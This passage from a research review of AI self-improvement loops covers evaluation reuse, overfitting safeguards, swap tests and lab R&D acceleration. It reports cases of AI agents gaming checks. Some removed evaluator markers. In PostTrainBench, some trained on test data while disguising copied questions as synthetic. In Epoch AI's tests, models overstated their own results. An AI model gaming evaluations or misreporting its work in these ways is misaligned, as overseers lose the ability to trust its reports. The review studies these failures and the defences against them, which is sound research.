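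The starting agent did this in 55% of 38 combinations of kernel and training program, the agent from step 47 in 39%, and the final agent in 32%. The human-built production agent did it in 39%. The loop had never scored this behaviour.

The fall from 55% to 32% is a difference of only nine cases out of 38, so its exact size is uncertain. The measure also counts kernels that are slow in real training even though nothing about them was designed for the test. An agent could also lower its rate by finding fewer speed-ups.

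If the fall is real, the private grade is a plausible cause. It penalises agents that tailor their programs to the public scores, which could favour general habits that also help with kernels. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, the exploit raised the score that the loop used for selection.

A more direct explanation is that, whenever the model writes code, the final agent's prompts include a statement that private data will determine the score and an instruction to prefer robust approaches. The researchers did not identify which rewrites caused the fall, but running the final agent on the same kernels without this text would test the explanation.

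The two results also concern different evaluators. The Darwin Gödel Machine agent defeated the check that scored the agents, while the kernel experiment measured how AIDE²'s agents treated the tests they were given for a task. An agent could game its task tests less and still benefit from a flaw in how it is scored.

AIDE² encountered such a flaw. One task's private scoring script failed every test case if a single case crashed, and the final agent includes a patch that prevents this. The researchers note that the system repaired the evaluation instead of exploiting it, but selection would reward either change if it raised the grade. The patch may also explain some of the final agent's higher grade, since earlier agents could lose all their marks on that task after one crash. The outside benchmarks did not use the script, so their results are unaffected.

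### Reward hacking learned through gradients

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to exploit the same kinds of flaw. The model in the self-judging experiment described earlier learned to give wrong answers that its judge accepted. Chen, Zhu and Zheng also cite evidence that prolonged training against a learned reward model can lower the quality the reward was supposed to measure.

Reinforcement learning can make exploits much more common than best-of-n sampling can. Suppose a model cannot solve a task honestly but exploits a flaw in 1% of its attempts. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 attempts yields an exploit 15% of the time, without changing the model. Reinforcement learning makes the exploit more likely each time it succeeds, so the model can come to use it in almost every attempt.

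Developers often limit this by subtracting a penalty for moving away from the original model. If $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the objective is

$$E_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $\pi$ is the trained model's distribution of answers and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the original model's. Beirami and colleagues give the known solution, in which each answer's original probability is multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. If the exploit earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, then $\beta = 0.5$ raises the exploit's share from 1% to about 7%. With $\beta = 0.1$, it rises to more than 99%. The penalty limits all movement away from the original model, so a value strong enough to suppress the exploit also slows honest improvement.

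In a harness loop, a single accepted edit can make an exploit persist. Once the loop accepts an edit that removes the markers, every later version lacks them unless another edit puts them back. The model proposing edits may also find the exploit by reading how the evaluator works, whereas reinforcement learning usually has to sample an exploit before it can reward it.

Harness exploits are easier to find and undo than exploits a model learns through gradient-based training. Zhang and colleagues could identify the lines that removed the markers, and their archive still contained versions without that change. A learned exploit leaves no such lines, so developers have to recognise it from the model's behaviour. It may also spread to other situations. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite experiments in which models trained in environments with exploitable rewards went on to tamper with the reward itself.

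## Keeping evaluation data out of the loop

Training on test tasks spoils them as a test. Using them only for scoring can also spoil them, though more slowly, because each score influences which candidate a loop keeps and what it tries next.

### How a held-out set stops being held out

Suppose a script tests each version of the coding agent on 100 hidden tasks and reports only how many it solves. A new file-editing tool raises the score from 40 to 43, so the agent keeps the tool and designs its next changes around it. If the tool happens to suit two of those particular tasks, later versions keep that lucky gain and may add to it. The agent's code now depends on the hidden tasks, even though no gradient was computed from them.

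Adaptive reuse occurs when earlier results on a data set shape the candidates later evaluated on it. It can do more damage than picking the luckiest of many independent scores, as in the null loop, because a candidate can combine many small chance gains.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrated this on data that contained nothing to learn. Their training and held-out sets each had 10,000 examples, with 10,000 random attributes per example and a label chosen by coin flip. A simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least one standard deviation from zero in each. It then combined 500 of them into a classifier by a simple vote. The classifier scored over 63% on the held-out set, although no classifier can have a true accuracy above 50% on such data.

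The 63% figure follows from the selection rule. Attributes that pass have an average held-out correlation of about 1.5 standard deviations, which is 0.015 with 10,000 examples. The sum of 500 such attributes has a mean of about 7.6 in the direction of the right label and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{500} \approx 22.4$. The mean is therefore 0.34 standard deviations from zero, so a normally distributed sum gives the right label 63% of the time.

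Simply picking the best classifier would have done far less harm. The best of a million independent classifiers, all fixed in advance, would have scored only about 52.4%.

### How much each kind of feedback reveals

A loop can overfit to hidden tasks only through the feedback it receives about them. If the improver's other data and random choices are fixed, and the feedback over a whole run can take only $N$ different forms, the run can end in at most $N$ different systems. We can list those systems without looking at the hidden tasks, so ordinary statistics apply to each one.

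For one fixed system, the chance that its score on $n$ tasks differs from its true performance by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$. Adding up this chance over all $N$ systems shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, none of their scores is off by more than

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The table applies this to a loop with 2,000 hidden tasks and 99 rounds, at 95% confidence. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer, so $b$ bits of feedback can take $2^b$ different values.

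| What the improver learns each round | Most it can learn in 99 rounds | Largest possible error in the final score |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the candidate solved each task | 198,000 bits | No useful limit |
| The total score | 1,086 bits | 43 points |
| Whether the loop accepted the candidate | 99 bits | 13 points |
| The same, with at most seven acceptances allowed | 34 bits | 8 points |
| Nothing, with one candidate fixed in advance | 0 bits | 3 points |

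Limiting the number of acceptances helps because there are far fewer ways to accept exactly seven of 99 rounds than to accept or reject each round freely.

These are worst-case limits, and a real improver may exploit very little of what it learns. They still suggest that the improver should get task-level results, which are the most useful for diagnosing failures, from the feedback data. It needs only the decision from the selection data. AIDE²'s outer agent saw a total grade for each version, so that loop belongs in the second row.

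### Answering only when it matters

Dwork and colleagues proposed Thresholdout, an algorithm for reusing a held-out set many times. When an analyst submits a classifier, the algorithm compares its accuracy on the training and held-out sets. If the two are close, it confirms only that they agree. If they differ by more than a threshold, it reports the held-out accuracy with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget of such answers. The algorithm also adds noise to the threshold, so its answers depend very little on any single held-out example, a property called differential privacy.

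The number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided the analyst doesn't overfit too often. In the coin-flip experiment, it prevented the false discovery, although its reported accuracy could be off by four points. When 20 attributes carried a real signal, the analyst still found a good classifier. A self-improvement loop could use feedback data in place of the training set, so that the improver would learn its held-out score only when it differed from its score on the feedback data.

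Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a simpler rule for machine-learning competitions, where participants submit many entries and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The rule publishes a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a fixed margin, and rounds the published score to a multiple of that margin. For example, with a margin of 0.01 and a previous best error rate of 0.30, an entry with an error rate of 0.295 gets the old 0.30 back, while one with 0.287 gets 0.29.

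Because error rates lie between 0 and 1, a margin of 0.01 allows only about 100 improvements, however many entries a participant submits. Blum and Hardt prove that the leaderboard's error after $k$ entries is at most on the order of $(\log k / n)^{1/3}$. When the organiser publishes every score, as on the competition site Kaggle, the worst-case error grows with $\sqrt{k}$. On the entries from one Kaggle competition, a version of the Ladder withheld small improvements and still produced almost the same leaderboard as Kaggle's own method.

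The guarantee weakens if one participant uses several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Parallel agents that query the same tasks separately and share their results would create the same problem.

### Why reused benchmarks have held up

Researchers have reused the same machine-learning benchmarks for years with few of these protections, yet two studies from 2019 found much less overfitting than the theory allows. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by following the original procedures. Models were noticeably less accurate on the new images, but improvements on the old test sets mostly carried over. This suggests that accuracy fell because the new images were harder, not because researchers had fitted their models to the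 old ones. Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings in over 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

Competing models tend to make similar predictions, which may limit overfitting to the test set by giving researchers fewer independent chances to get lucky. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, propose that overfitting is also limited because successful methods usually have short descriptions. If a competent engineer can rebuild a model from a few words, those words can't contain much accidental detail from the test set.

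They tested this with research agents running on Claude Opus, on eight tasks including image classification and language modelling.

1. An explorer agent improved a model over up to several hundred rounds and saw its total score on a validation set each time.
2. Another agent summarised the winning approach in at most 32 tokens.
3. A fresh agent received only this summary, the training data and basic starting code, and built its own model.

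With a summary, the fresh agent matched the explorer's performance at 38 of 41 points along the runs. Without one, it reached only the level of the explorer's first attempt. In one case, the explorer had trained a language model with about 30 non-default choices, and a 16-token summary was enough to recover its performance, but an eight-token summary was not.

Bertran and colleagues also tested an explorer that got only a yes-or-no answer on whether each model was the best so far. On all eight tasks, it did as well as or slightly better than explorers that saw full scores. With at most 50 models, there are only about 14 million possible sequences of answers by the seventh improvement. On the five classification tasks, this small number guaranteed that validation accuracy differed from true accuracy by at most 0.6 to 2.5 points, depending on the task and the stage of the run. The measured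 differences were at most 1.9 points.

To check that the summaries could expose overfitting, the researchers gave explorers the validation examples and told them to maximise validation performance by any means. At 38 of 102 points, validation performance was more than 10% better than performance on separate data. In all 38 cases, fresh agents given 128-token summaries failed to reproduce the explorer's score. They failed in only six of the other 64.

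This is good evidence that ordinary model development leaves little room for overfitting, but it cannot show that small gains are real. The fresh agent counted as a match even if it fell up to 5% short in relative terms, which is more than many loops gain from an accepted change. The formal guarantee for a 32-token summary is also loose. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation examples, it allows an error of about 20 points. An evolved harness may also be much harder to summarise than a training recipe, especially if it contains many special-case rules.

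### Noise that looks like overfitting

Research agents often choose programs that do better on validation data than on the final test. Toledo and colleagues found that choosing by test score instead would have raised the share of runs that earned medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. Earlier studies also found that an agent's submissions could get worse when it searched longer, apparently because it overfit to the validation data.

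Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, attribute this decline mainly to noisy evaluation. In the earlier systems, each agent chose its own validation split and reported its own score. A program could win because its split happened to be easy or a bug in the scoring code gave it a perfect score.

AIRA2 instead uses one fixed split of the labelled data. The agent trains on 80%. A separate process scores every program on another 10%, whose labels the agent cannot see, and these scores guide the search. AIRA2 uses the last 10% only to choose which program to submit.

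The researchers tested the system on 30 Kaggle competitions and measured its percentile rank on the human leaderboards.

| Evaluation method | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agents choose their own splits and report their own scores | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Fixed, hidden and external evaluation | 71.8 | 76.0 |

This comparison changes several things at once, so it does not show which mattered most. A further test addresses overfitting more directly by comparing results when the final program is chosen with the 10% of the data that guided the search and when it is chosen with the unused 10%. If the search had overfitted to the data that guided it, choosing with those data should have given clearly worse results. The difference was marginal, and test performance kept improving either way.

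The fixed split probably helps because all programs are evaluated on the same examples, so none can gain an advantage from an unusually easy split. Hambardzumyan and colleagues caution that true overfitting could still become a problem as agents use more computing power.

### Testing every accepted change

Even if a loop's final score holds up, many of the changes it accepted may have done nothing. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduces REUSE, an acceptance rule meant to prevent this. If the error level is set to 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that every change accepted during the run is a real improvement.

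REUSE compares each candidate with the incumbent on the same tasks and counts only the tasks where one succeeds and the other fails. If the candidate is no better, it wins each of these tasks with a probability of at most one half. The paired sign test calculates how likely a fair coin, flipped once per counted task, would be to produce at least as many wins. Suppose the two systems differ on 200 of 2,000 tasks, and the candidate wins 120 and loses 80. Its score is 2 percentage points higher, and a fair coin would land heads at least 120 times in 200 flips about 0.3% of the time.

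That would be convincing for a single planned comparison, but a loop makes many, and its earlier results influence which candidates it tests later. REUSE therefore gives the improver only the identity of the accepted candidate, if any. The improver may use separate development data, but it never receives a score from the evaluation tasks.

This restriction makes it possible to count every comparison that could arise. With the improver's other data and random choices fixed, each possible history of decisions leads to a particular incumbent and a particular set of new candidates. The run follows only one of these histories, but REUSE divides the error level among all of them. In round $t$, after $p$ acceptances and with $K$ candidates per round, each comparison gets

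$$\delta_{t,p} = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}\,K^{p+1}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the overall error level. The factors $t(t+1)$ and $(p+1)(p+2)$ spread it over rounds and numbers of acceptances so that the total never exceeds $\alpha$. The rest of the denominator counts the possible histories and the candidates in the current round.

Take round 10 after two acceptances, with eight candidates per round and $\alpha = 0.05$. The two acceptances could have come in any of $\binom{9}{2} = 36$ pairs of rounds, and each could have picked any of eight candidates. This gives $36 \times 8^2 = 2{,}304$ histories, or 18,432 comparisons when we include the eight candidates now under test. Each gets

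$$\frac{0.05}{110 \times 12 \times 18{,}432} \approx 2 \times 10^{-9},$$

or about 2 in a billion. REUSE uses half of this for the sign test and half to calculate a guaranteed minimum gain.

Such a strict test can detect only fairly large improvements. If the systems differ on a share $d$ of the tasks, the smallest gain that REUSE can reliably detect is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{2d\,\ln(2/\delta_{t,p})}{n}}.$$

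With $d = 10\%$, the required margin is about 4.5 points for 2,000 tasks and 2 points for 10,000. On 2,000 tasks, the systems differ on 200, and a candidate would have to win about 145 of those. A single test at the 5% level would require about 113. The required margin is lower in the first round, at about 2.7 points, and rises as the number of possible histories grows.

The guarantee assumes that the evaluation tasks are a random sample of the work the system is meant to do, and that they influence the search only through the decisions. The second assumption fails if the model saw the tasks during pretraining.

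### What the strict test bought

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a loop that improved a program for predicting forest types from map data. In each of 200 rounds, a small Qwen model proposed up to eight changes to the program's settings. They ran each acceptance rule 30 times with evaluation sets of 2,000 and 10,000 examples. They measured the true effect of every accepted change on 50,000 separate examples and called a change false if it brought no improvement on those examples.

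| Acceptance rule | True gain, 2,000 examples | Accepted per run | False changes in 30 runs | True gain, 10,000 examples | Accepted per run | False changes in 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best of the candidates if it beats the incumbent | 7.04 points | 13.0 | 75 | 7.19 points | 14.2 | 71 |
| Test each candidate at the 5% level | 6.45 | 6.4 | 4 | 7.23 | 8.1 | 3 |
| Divide the 5% equally among 1,600 comparisons | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0 | 6.90 | 6.5 | 0 |
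| REUSE | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0 | 7.19 | 5.9 | 0 |

With 2,000 examples, 19% of the changes accepted by the simplest rule were false, but its final programs were as good as those from REUSE. The false changes did little lasting harm, since the worst lowered accuracy by 0.9 points while the full run raised it by about 7. In this experiment, strict control made individual steps trustworthy but did not produce a better final system.

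Trustworthy steps could still be valuable if a change is hard to undo or needs approval. Using only the reused examples, REUSE can also guarantee a minimum total gain. By comparing the final program directly with the first, it certified an average gain of 3.1 points with 2,000 examples and 5.3 points with 10,000. The actual gain was at least as large as the certified one in all 60 runs.

REUSE first screened changes on 20,000 development examples and submitted only promising ones to the final test. This advantage makes its comparison with the other strict rule less informative. In a follow-up with ten runs, REUSE used the evaluation set only about four times per run. A version that tested a candidate on the evaluation set every round accepted an average of only one change per run with 2,000 examples. Much of REUSE's success therefore depends on having plenty of development data.

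The experiment also provides little evidence that adaptive reuse itself caused harm. The rule that divided the 5% equally doesn't account for adaptive reuse and lets the improver see full scores, but it accepted no false changes either. Most of the errors under the simplest rule probably came from accepting small differences without any test. REUSE's full accounting matters more as protection against an improver that is better at exploiting its feedback.

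### When agents train on the test data

All these methods assume that the agent cannot get the evaluation data some other way. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents a small language model, internet access and ten hours on one GPU to train the model to do as well as possible on a target benchmark. The rules prohibited training on the test data, and a language model checked the agents' code for violations.

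The check flagged 23 cases of contamination across five agents, which included four types.

- Some agents downloaded the benchmark and trained on it. One repeated all 448 questions from a science benchmark ten times, with a comment in the code stating that the purpose was to overfit.
- Some copied test questions into their scripts and labelled them as synthetic examples. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 also renamed the functions in the copied problems.
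- Some studied the evaluation and wrote training examples to match. Opus 4.6 looked up which numbered test items the model had failed and targeted those failures.
- Opus 4.6 also used a public data set that contained problems derived from the benchmark.

An agent can accidentally contaminate its training data. One benchmark's public files had a section labelled "train" that contained the test questions, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on it. Generating examples from known test failures is also contamination, even though a good improver should do this with failures from the feedback data.

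Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding such shortcuts, because Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the most flags (12 in 84 runs). The evidence for a general trend is weak, since the second-best agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had no flags. The language model that checked for violations may also have missed some or flagged runs that had none.

The agents generally knew the rules, and some restated them in their notes, so instructions alone are not a reliable safeguard. It is safer to keep the evaluation data out of the agent's reach, as AIRA2 does with its labels. This is impossible when the test is already public, so new or private tasks are especially valuable for an audit.

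### When the audit shares the judge's bias

Even new tasks can give a misleading result if the grader makes the same mistakes as the evaluator that guided the loop. Suppose a language model that tends to overrate long answers selects between versions of a writing assistant. The assistant will learn to write long answers. If the developers use the same model to grade the assistant's answers to new questions, it will overrate those too.

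Chen, Zhu and Zheng express this as an equation. Let $b$ be the amount by which the selection judge overrates a system, and let $\lambda$ be the share of this bias that the audit grader has in common with it. If the audit grader's other errors average out to zero, then

$$\text{audited gain} - \text{true gain} = \lambda\,(b_{\text{final}} - b_{\text{start}}),$$

where each quantity is an average over possible runs. If the assistant truly improves by 2 points while the judge's bias in its favour grows by 10, the selection score rises by 12. With $\lambda = 0.6$, the audit reports a gain of 8 points, four times the true one. More test questions would make that figure more precise without bringing it any closer to 2.

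A judge from another company does not guarantee that $\lambda$ is small. In the self-judging experiment with maths problems, judges from other model families accepted many of the same wrong answers. To estimate the shared bias, developers need a reference whose errors are unrelated to it, such as a program that checks the answers, a fixed set of labelled examples, or a panel of experts whose agreement has been measured. Such references are easy to find for code and mathematics but often unavailable for open-ended writing.

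Many studies do not even separate the tasks used for selection from those used for evaluation. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 114 studies, 90 of which describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement. Of those 90, 60% reported results on tasks that were not used for any selection. In a smaller random sample, which a person coded independently and a third reader checked, the share among studies describing themselves this way was 45%. The lower figure may be more accurate, because most of the full count relied on AI-assisted coding, and the third reader nearly always sided with the human coder when the two disagreed.

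## Testing whether the improver itself gets better

A careful audit can show that a loop's final system is better than its first, but not that the improver got better, because a fixed improver can also produce a long series of gains. The pattern of the gains doesn't show whether the improver got better either. Gains may shrink as the system approaches the highest possible score, even while the improver gets better, and they may grow because a fixed improver has reached a system that is easier to improve.

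### Why rising scores cannot answer the question

Chen, Zhu and Zheng illustrate the problem with two systems, A and B, that both score zero. Any improver raises A's score by 0.1 on average and B's by 0.8. If a loop uses its earlier improver on A and its later one on B, the later one appears better by 0.7, although the two are equally good.

| | Earlier improver | Later improver |
|---|---|---|
| Starting from system A | 0.1 (observed) | 0.1 (not observed) |
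| Starting from system B | 0.8 (not observed) | 0.8 (observed) |

The two observed gains fit the opposite explanation equally well: the starting system made no difference, and the later improver really was eight times as effective. In that case, the later improver would gain 0.8 from A and the earlier one 0.1 from B. The run included neither combination, so its results don't show which explanation is correct.

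Systems with equal scores can differ in this way. One agent may score zero on an exam because it cannot answer any of the questions. Another may score zero because it writes correct answers in a format the grading script cannot parse, so a small change to its code would raise its score a lot.

More generally, let $g(s, I)$ be the expected gain, measured by an audit, when improver $I$ works on system $s$ with a fixed budget. A later improver $I'$ is better than $I$ at $s$ if

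$$g(s, I') > g(s, I).$$

A run provides evidence only about the pairs that occur in it, $(S_0, I_0)$, $(S_1, I_1)$ and so on, which lie along the diagonal of a table like the one above. Chen, Zhu and Zheng prove that if the state of the system completely determines which improver works on it, the results of any number of runs are compatible with an improver that has no effect. Longer runs and repeat runs only fill in more of the diagonal. Real loops may provide a little more information, because two runs can by chance pair the same system with different improvers. But a loop that changes its improver only through its own accepted edits comes close to the case in the proof.

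### The swap test

The remedy is a swap test, which tries one of the missing combinations by giving both improvers the same starting system and budget, then auditing the results. In the example, both improvers would gain 0.1 from system A, so the apparent advantage would disappear.

It is difficult to decide what belongs to the starting system and what belongs to the improver. For robots, Han, Luo and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* that both improvers being compared start with the same control policy and memory for doing tasks. Each improver keeps its own code for producing updates, that code's settings, and its memory of its own work.

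A coding agent that edits itself uses the same file-editing tool for coding tasks and for changing its own code, so the part that does the tasks is harder to separate from the part that makes the improvements. Researchers could instead have the early and late agents each edit a copy of the original agent, then compare the edited copies.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe a clear example of a swap test from a system called MetaRSI. Its researchers made two copies of one released system and gave both the same budget. The original improver raised the first copy's score by 4.9 points, and the updated improver raised the second copy's by 7.2. Chen, Zhu and Zheng do not count an experiment with a system called SwarmRSI as one, because the later improver also had a record of earlier research that contained parts of solutions, which gave it a better starting point.

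A swap test's result also depends on which model runs the improver and which system it starts from. In STOP, a 2024 system in which a program for improving code rewrites itself, the rewritten program helped when it ran on GPT-4 but not when it ran on GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. Averaging results over several starting systems chosen in advance gives better evidence than testing only one.

Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, require more than one successful swap. What a system retains from earlier improvements must make its next revision better, and the improved improver must help produce its own next improvement. Testing the second requirement takes at least two rounds. They reviewed robot studies and found none that had isolated a gain due to recursion. Showing that improvement compounds would also require a series of swap tests in which the advantage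 of later improvers grows.

### AIDE²'s ignition test

In the main AIDE² run, a human-built production agent wrote every change to the research agent. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* also describes an "ignition test", a swap test to see whether an agent discovered by the loop could do that job better.

Both arms started from the research agent accepted at step 47, and each consisted of three independent runs of 50 steps. In one arm, that agent also took over the outer role of proposing rewrites, while in the other the production agent kept that role.

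Final grades averaged 0.780 with the step-47 agent in the outer role and 0.782 with the production agent. The average reached its final range after about 20 steps with the step-47 agent and about 40 with the production agent. The researchers still call the result inconclusive, because the runs varied and there were only three per arm.

Suppose one improver is better than the other by one standard deviation between runs. By a standard calculation, a conclusive test would need about 16 runs per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. The main run took eight days for 99 proposals, so 32 runs of 50 steps each would take about 130 days if done one after another.

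The starting point may have made any difference between the improvers even harder to detect. Both averages are close to 0.778, the final grade of the main run. If changes to the harness cannot raise the grade much further on these tasks, a better improver would reach the same grade sooner, and speed would be more informative than the final grade. The test also compared grades that the loop had used for selection. The researchers judged it too expensive to audit each run's final agent on outside benchmarks.

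### Comparing with a frozen improver

A more common experiment runs the whole loop twice from the same starting point, once with an improver that can change and once with the original improver frozen. This tests whether letting the improver change helps over a full run. It does not directly compare an early improver with a late one, because the two runs soon work on different systems.

In the frozen version of the Darwin Gödel Machine, the original agent wrote every change. Zhang and colleagues also tested a greedy version, in which agents still edited themselves but the search always built on the best agent so far.

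| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Frozen improver | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Improver may change, greedy choice of parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The greedy version did almost as badly as the frozen one, even though its improver could change. This is direct evidence for keeping an archive. It also shows that a final score depends heavily on the route a search takes, so the 11-point gap is a poor measure of how much better the later agents were at editing.

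Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, while the frozen version scored 28%. But the two versions ran for the same number of rounds, and on SWE-bench the full system cost about \$22,000 while the frozen version cost about \$10,000. For the same money, the frozen version could have run for about twice as long, although its gains had already tapered off.

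The share of new versions that could still edit code is a better indication that the agents improved as editors. It was 51.3% in the full system and 32.5% in the frozen one. But this share depends on the condition of the agent being edited as well as the editor's skill, since an agent with good tools may be easier to modify safely.

The full system also left much of the improver fixed. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, followed a human-written prompt to diagnose failures and describe the next feature, and the agent only had to implement that feature.

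### Hyperagents

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed that restriction. Its system is a single editable program containing a task agent, which performs the tasks, and a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself. The rules for choosing parents and scoring agents stay fixed in the main experiments.

The first experiment compared an improver, or meta agent, that could change with one that was frozen, over 100 rounds and with five runs of each version. The tasks were predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and writing reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. With the changeable meta agent, the best agents had median test scores of 0.710 on paper review and 0.372 on robotics. With the frozen one, the medians were 0.0 and 0.213.

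The initial agent scored zero on paper review because its answers were not in the required format, so some of the gain came from fixing the format. The scoring made the formatting problem worse, because an agent that failed a short preliminary test in either domain received zero for all the remaining training tasks in both.

The second experiment comes much closer to a swap test. Zhang and colleagues froze meta agents from the earlier runs and gave them 50 rounds to build an agent for a new task, grading solutions to olympiad maths problems. Their original experiment moved the old task agent along with the meta agent, so Chen, Zhu and Zheng did not count it as a swap test. The November 2026 version of the paper separates the two and tests all four combinations.

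| Starting task agent | Meta agent | Median gain after 50 rounds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Initial | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.13 |
| From earlier runs | Initial | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.56 |
| Initial | From earlier runs | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| From earlier runs | From earlier runs | 0.63 | 0.54 to 0.63 |

The first and third rows have the same starting task agent and number of rounds and differ only in the meta agent, so the difference in their results is strong evidence that the loop produced a better improver for this starting point. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to features the meta agents had added to themselves, such as a record of which versions scored well and a memory of why earlier changes failed.

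It is less clear how far the result extends. The initial task agent again scored zero because of its output format, so the better meta agents may have gained much of their advantage by fixing the format. Paper review and maths grading also both require an agent to judge a long document and return one of a few labels, so lessons from the first could easily help with the second.

A longer experiment also suggests that the advantage was mainly a head start. When the meta agents could keep changing for 200 rounds, those from earlier runs produced graders that scored 0.640, compared with 0.610 for the initial meta agents. The difference was not statistically significant.

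A more demanding test would start from a system that already works. The researchers had one transferred meta agent improve a grader written by people, and after 200 rounds the grader's accuracy on the full benchmark had risen from 56.1% to 60.1%. They did not report what the initial meta agent would have achieved from the same grader, so we cannot attribute this gain to a better improver.

### How often researchers run these tests

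Few studies include a swap test. Chen, Zhu and Zheng drew the 114 studies in their census from 173 preprints posted by 17 October 2026 that used the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant.

Of the 90 studies that applied the label to their own systems, 60% evaluated the result on tasks not used for selection, but only 22% ran the whole loop at least twice and audited the results. Another 73% reported a single run or did not state the number of runs. A gain from a single run may be real but hard to repeat, because the loop may have found one useful change by luck.

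Claims that the improver itself got better had the weakest support. Of the 26 studies that made this claim, 23 reported a related comparison. The proposed method did better in 22 of those, but the studies used their comparisons to address different questions.

| Comparison reported | Studies, of 26 |
|---|---|
| Earlier and later improvers, same start, equal budget | 4 |
| Earlier and later improvers, same start, budgets not stated to be equal | 3 |
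| Improver allowed to change or frozen | 7 |
| Another comparison, such as freezing the evaluator | 9 |
| None | 3 |

The four include STOP, whose result was mixed, and MetaRSI. The evidence from a third, MASS, is less convincing because language models graded the gains, while scores on two benchmarks with executable tests stayed flat. AIDE² is not among the 26 because it does not claim to show a better improver.

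These counts describe what the papers report, so a study without a swap test may still have produced a better improver. The search also missed work that doesn't use the phrase, but a separate set of 20 well-known works gave similar results. Eight claimed a better improver, and only STOP ran a same-start comparison at equal budget. The November version of *Hyperagents* appeared after the census closed.

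The counts vary in reliability. An AI assistant read every paper and proposed the first codes, with supporting passages. A person then coded a random sample of 30 papers without seeing the assistant's codes. A third reader resolved the 177 disagreements and sided with the person in 174. The assistant's codes matched the final ones in 81% of cases.

Nobody checked most of the assistant's other codes individually. In the checked sample, 14% of the studies that applied the label to their own systems audited repeated runs, compared with 22% in the full count.

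The count of four is better supported. A separate coder, who had not seen the earlier codes, examined every study that claimed a better improver. The two codings agreed on the type of comparison in 81% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.74. Chen, Zhu and Zheng adopted the separate coder's judgements and then required identical starting materials, which ruled out two more comparisons.

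### The larger loop inside AI companies

The experiments above keep the loop small enough to study. At an AI company, people and agents work on the next model together by writing software, running experiments and preparing data. Gradient-based training turns the results into new weights, and the new model then helps with the following round. People choose the goals, divide up the computing power and decide what to release.

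AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies, including Anthropic, but that share is a poor measure of how much faster research has become. Suppose writing code takes up 40% of a project and AI makes that part ten times as fast. If everything else, such as waiting for training runs and deciding what to try next, takes as long as before, the project needs $0.6 + 0.04 = 64\%$ of the original time, so it runs about 1.6 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, the project would run only about 1.7 times as fast.

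METR, an independent evaluator, measured the pace of progress more directly in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using Anthropic's internal data, it estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR judged that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

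This is the best available evidence that a real development process has become a better improver with AI's help. Outsiders cannot fully check it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. The identification problem is also larger here, since the models, staff, computing power and research methods can all change between the two periods, and METR had to judge how much each contributed.

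In an amended securities filing of November 2026, Anthropic said it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on the overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

A company could approximate a swap test by randomly assigning similar research projects to teams using this year's model and teams using last year's. All teams would have the same computing budget and deadline, and reviewers would assess the results without knowing which model each team had used. The difference in results would show how much the newer model adds to research, separately from changes in staff or computing power.

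Another way to isolate AI's contribution is to have a model work on a research problem without human help. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-developed one that the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better, though they did not fully solve the task and already had information about the human method.

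METR's and Epoch AI's findings are compatible. METR's estimate is for people and AI working together, where people can choose the problems and discard bad results. Epoch AI tested whether models could come up with the central idea themselves. An AI system may greatly speed up a research team and still be a weak researcher on its own, although a test based on one training method cannot show how general that weakness is.

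### Does it count as self-improvement if people choose the goals?

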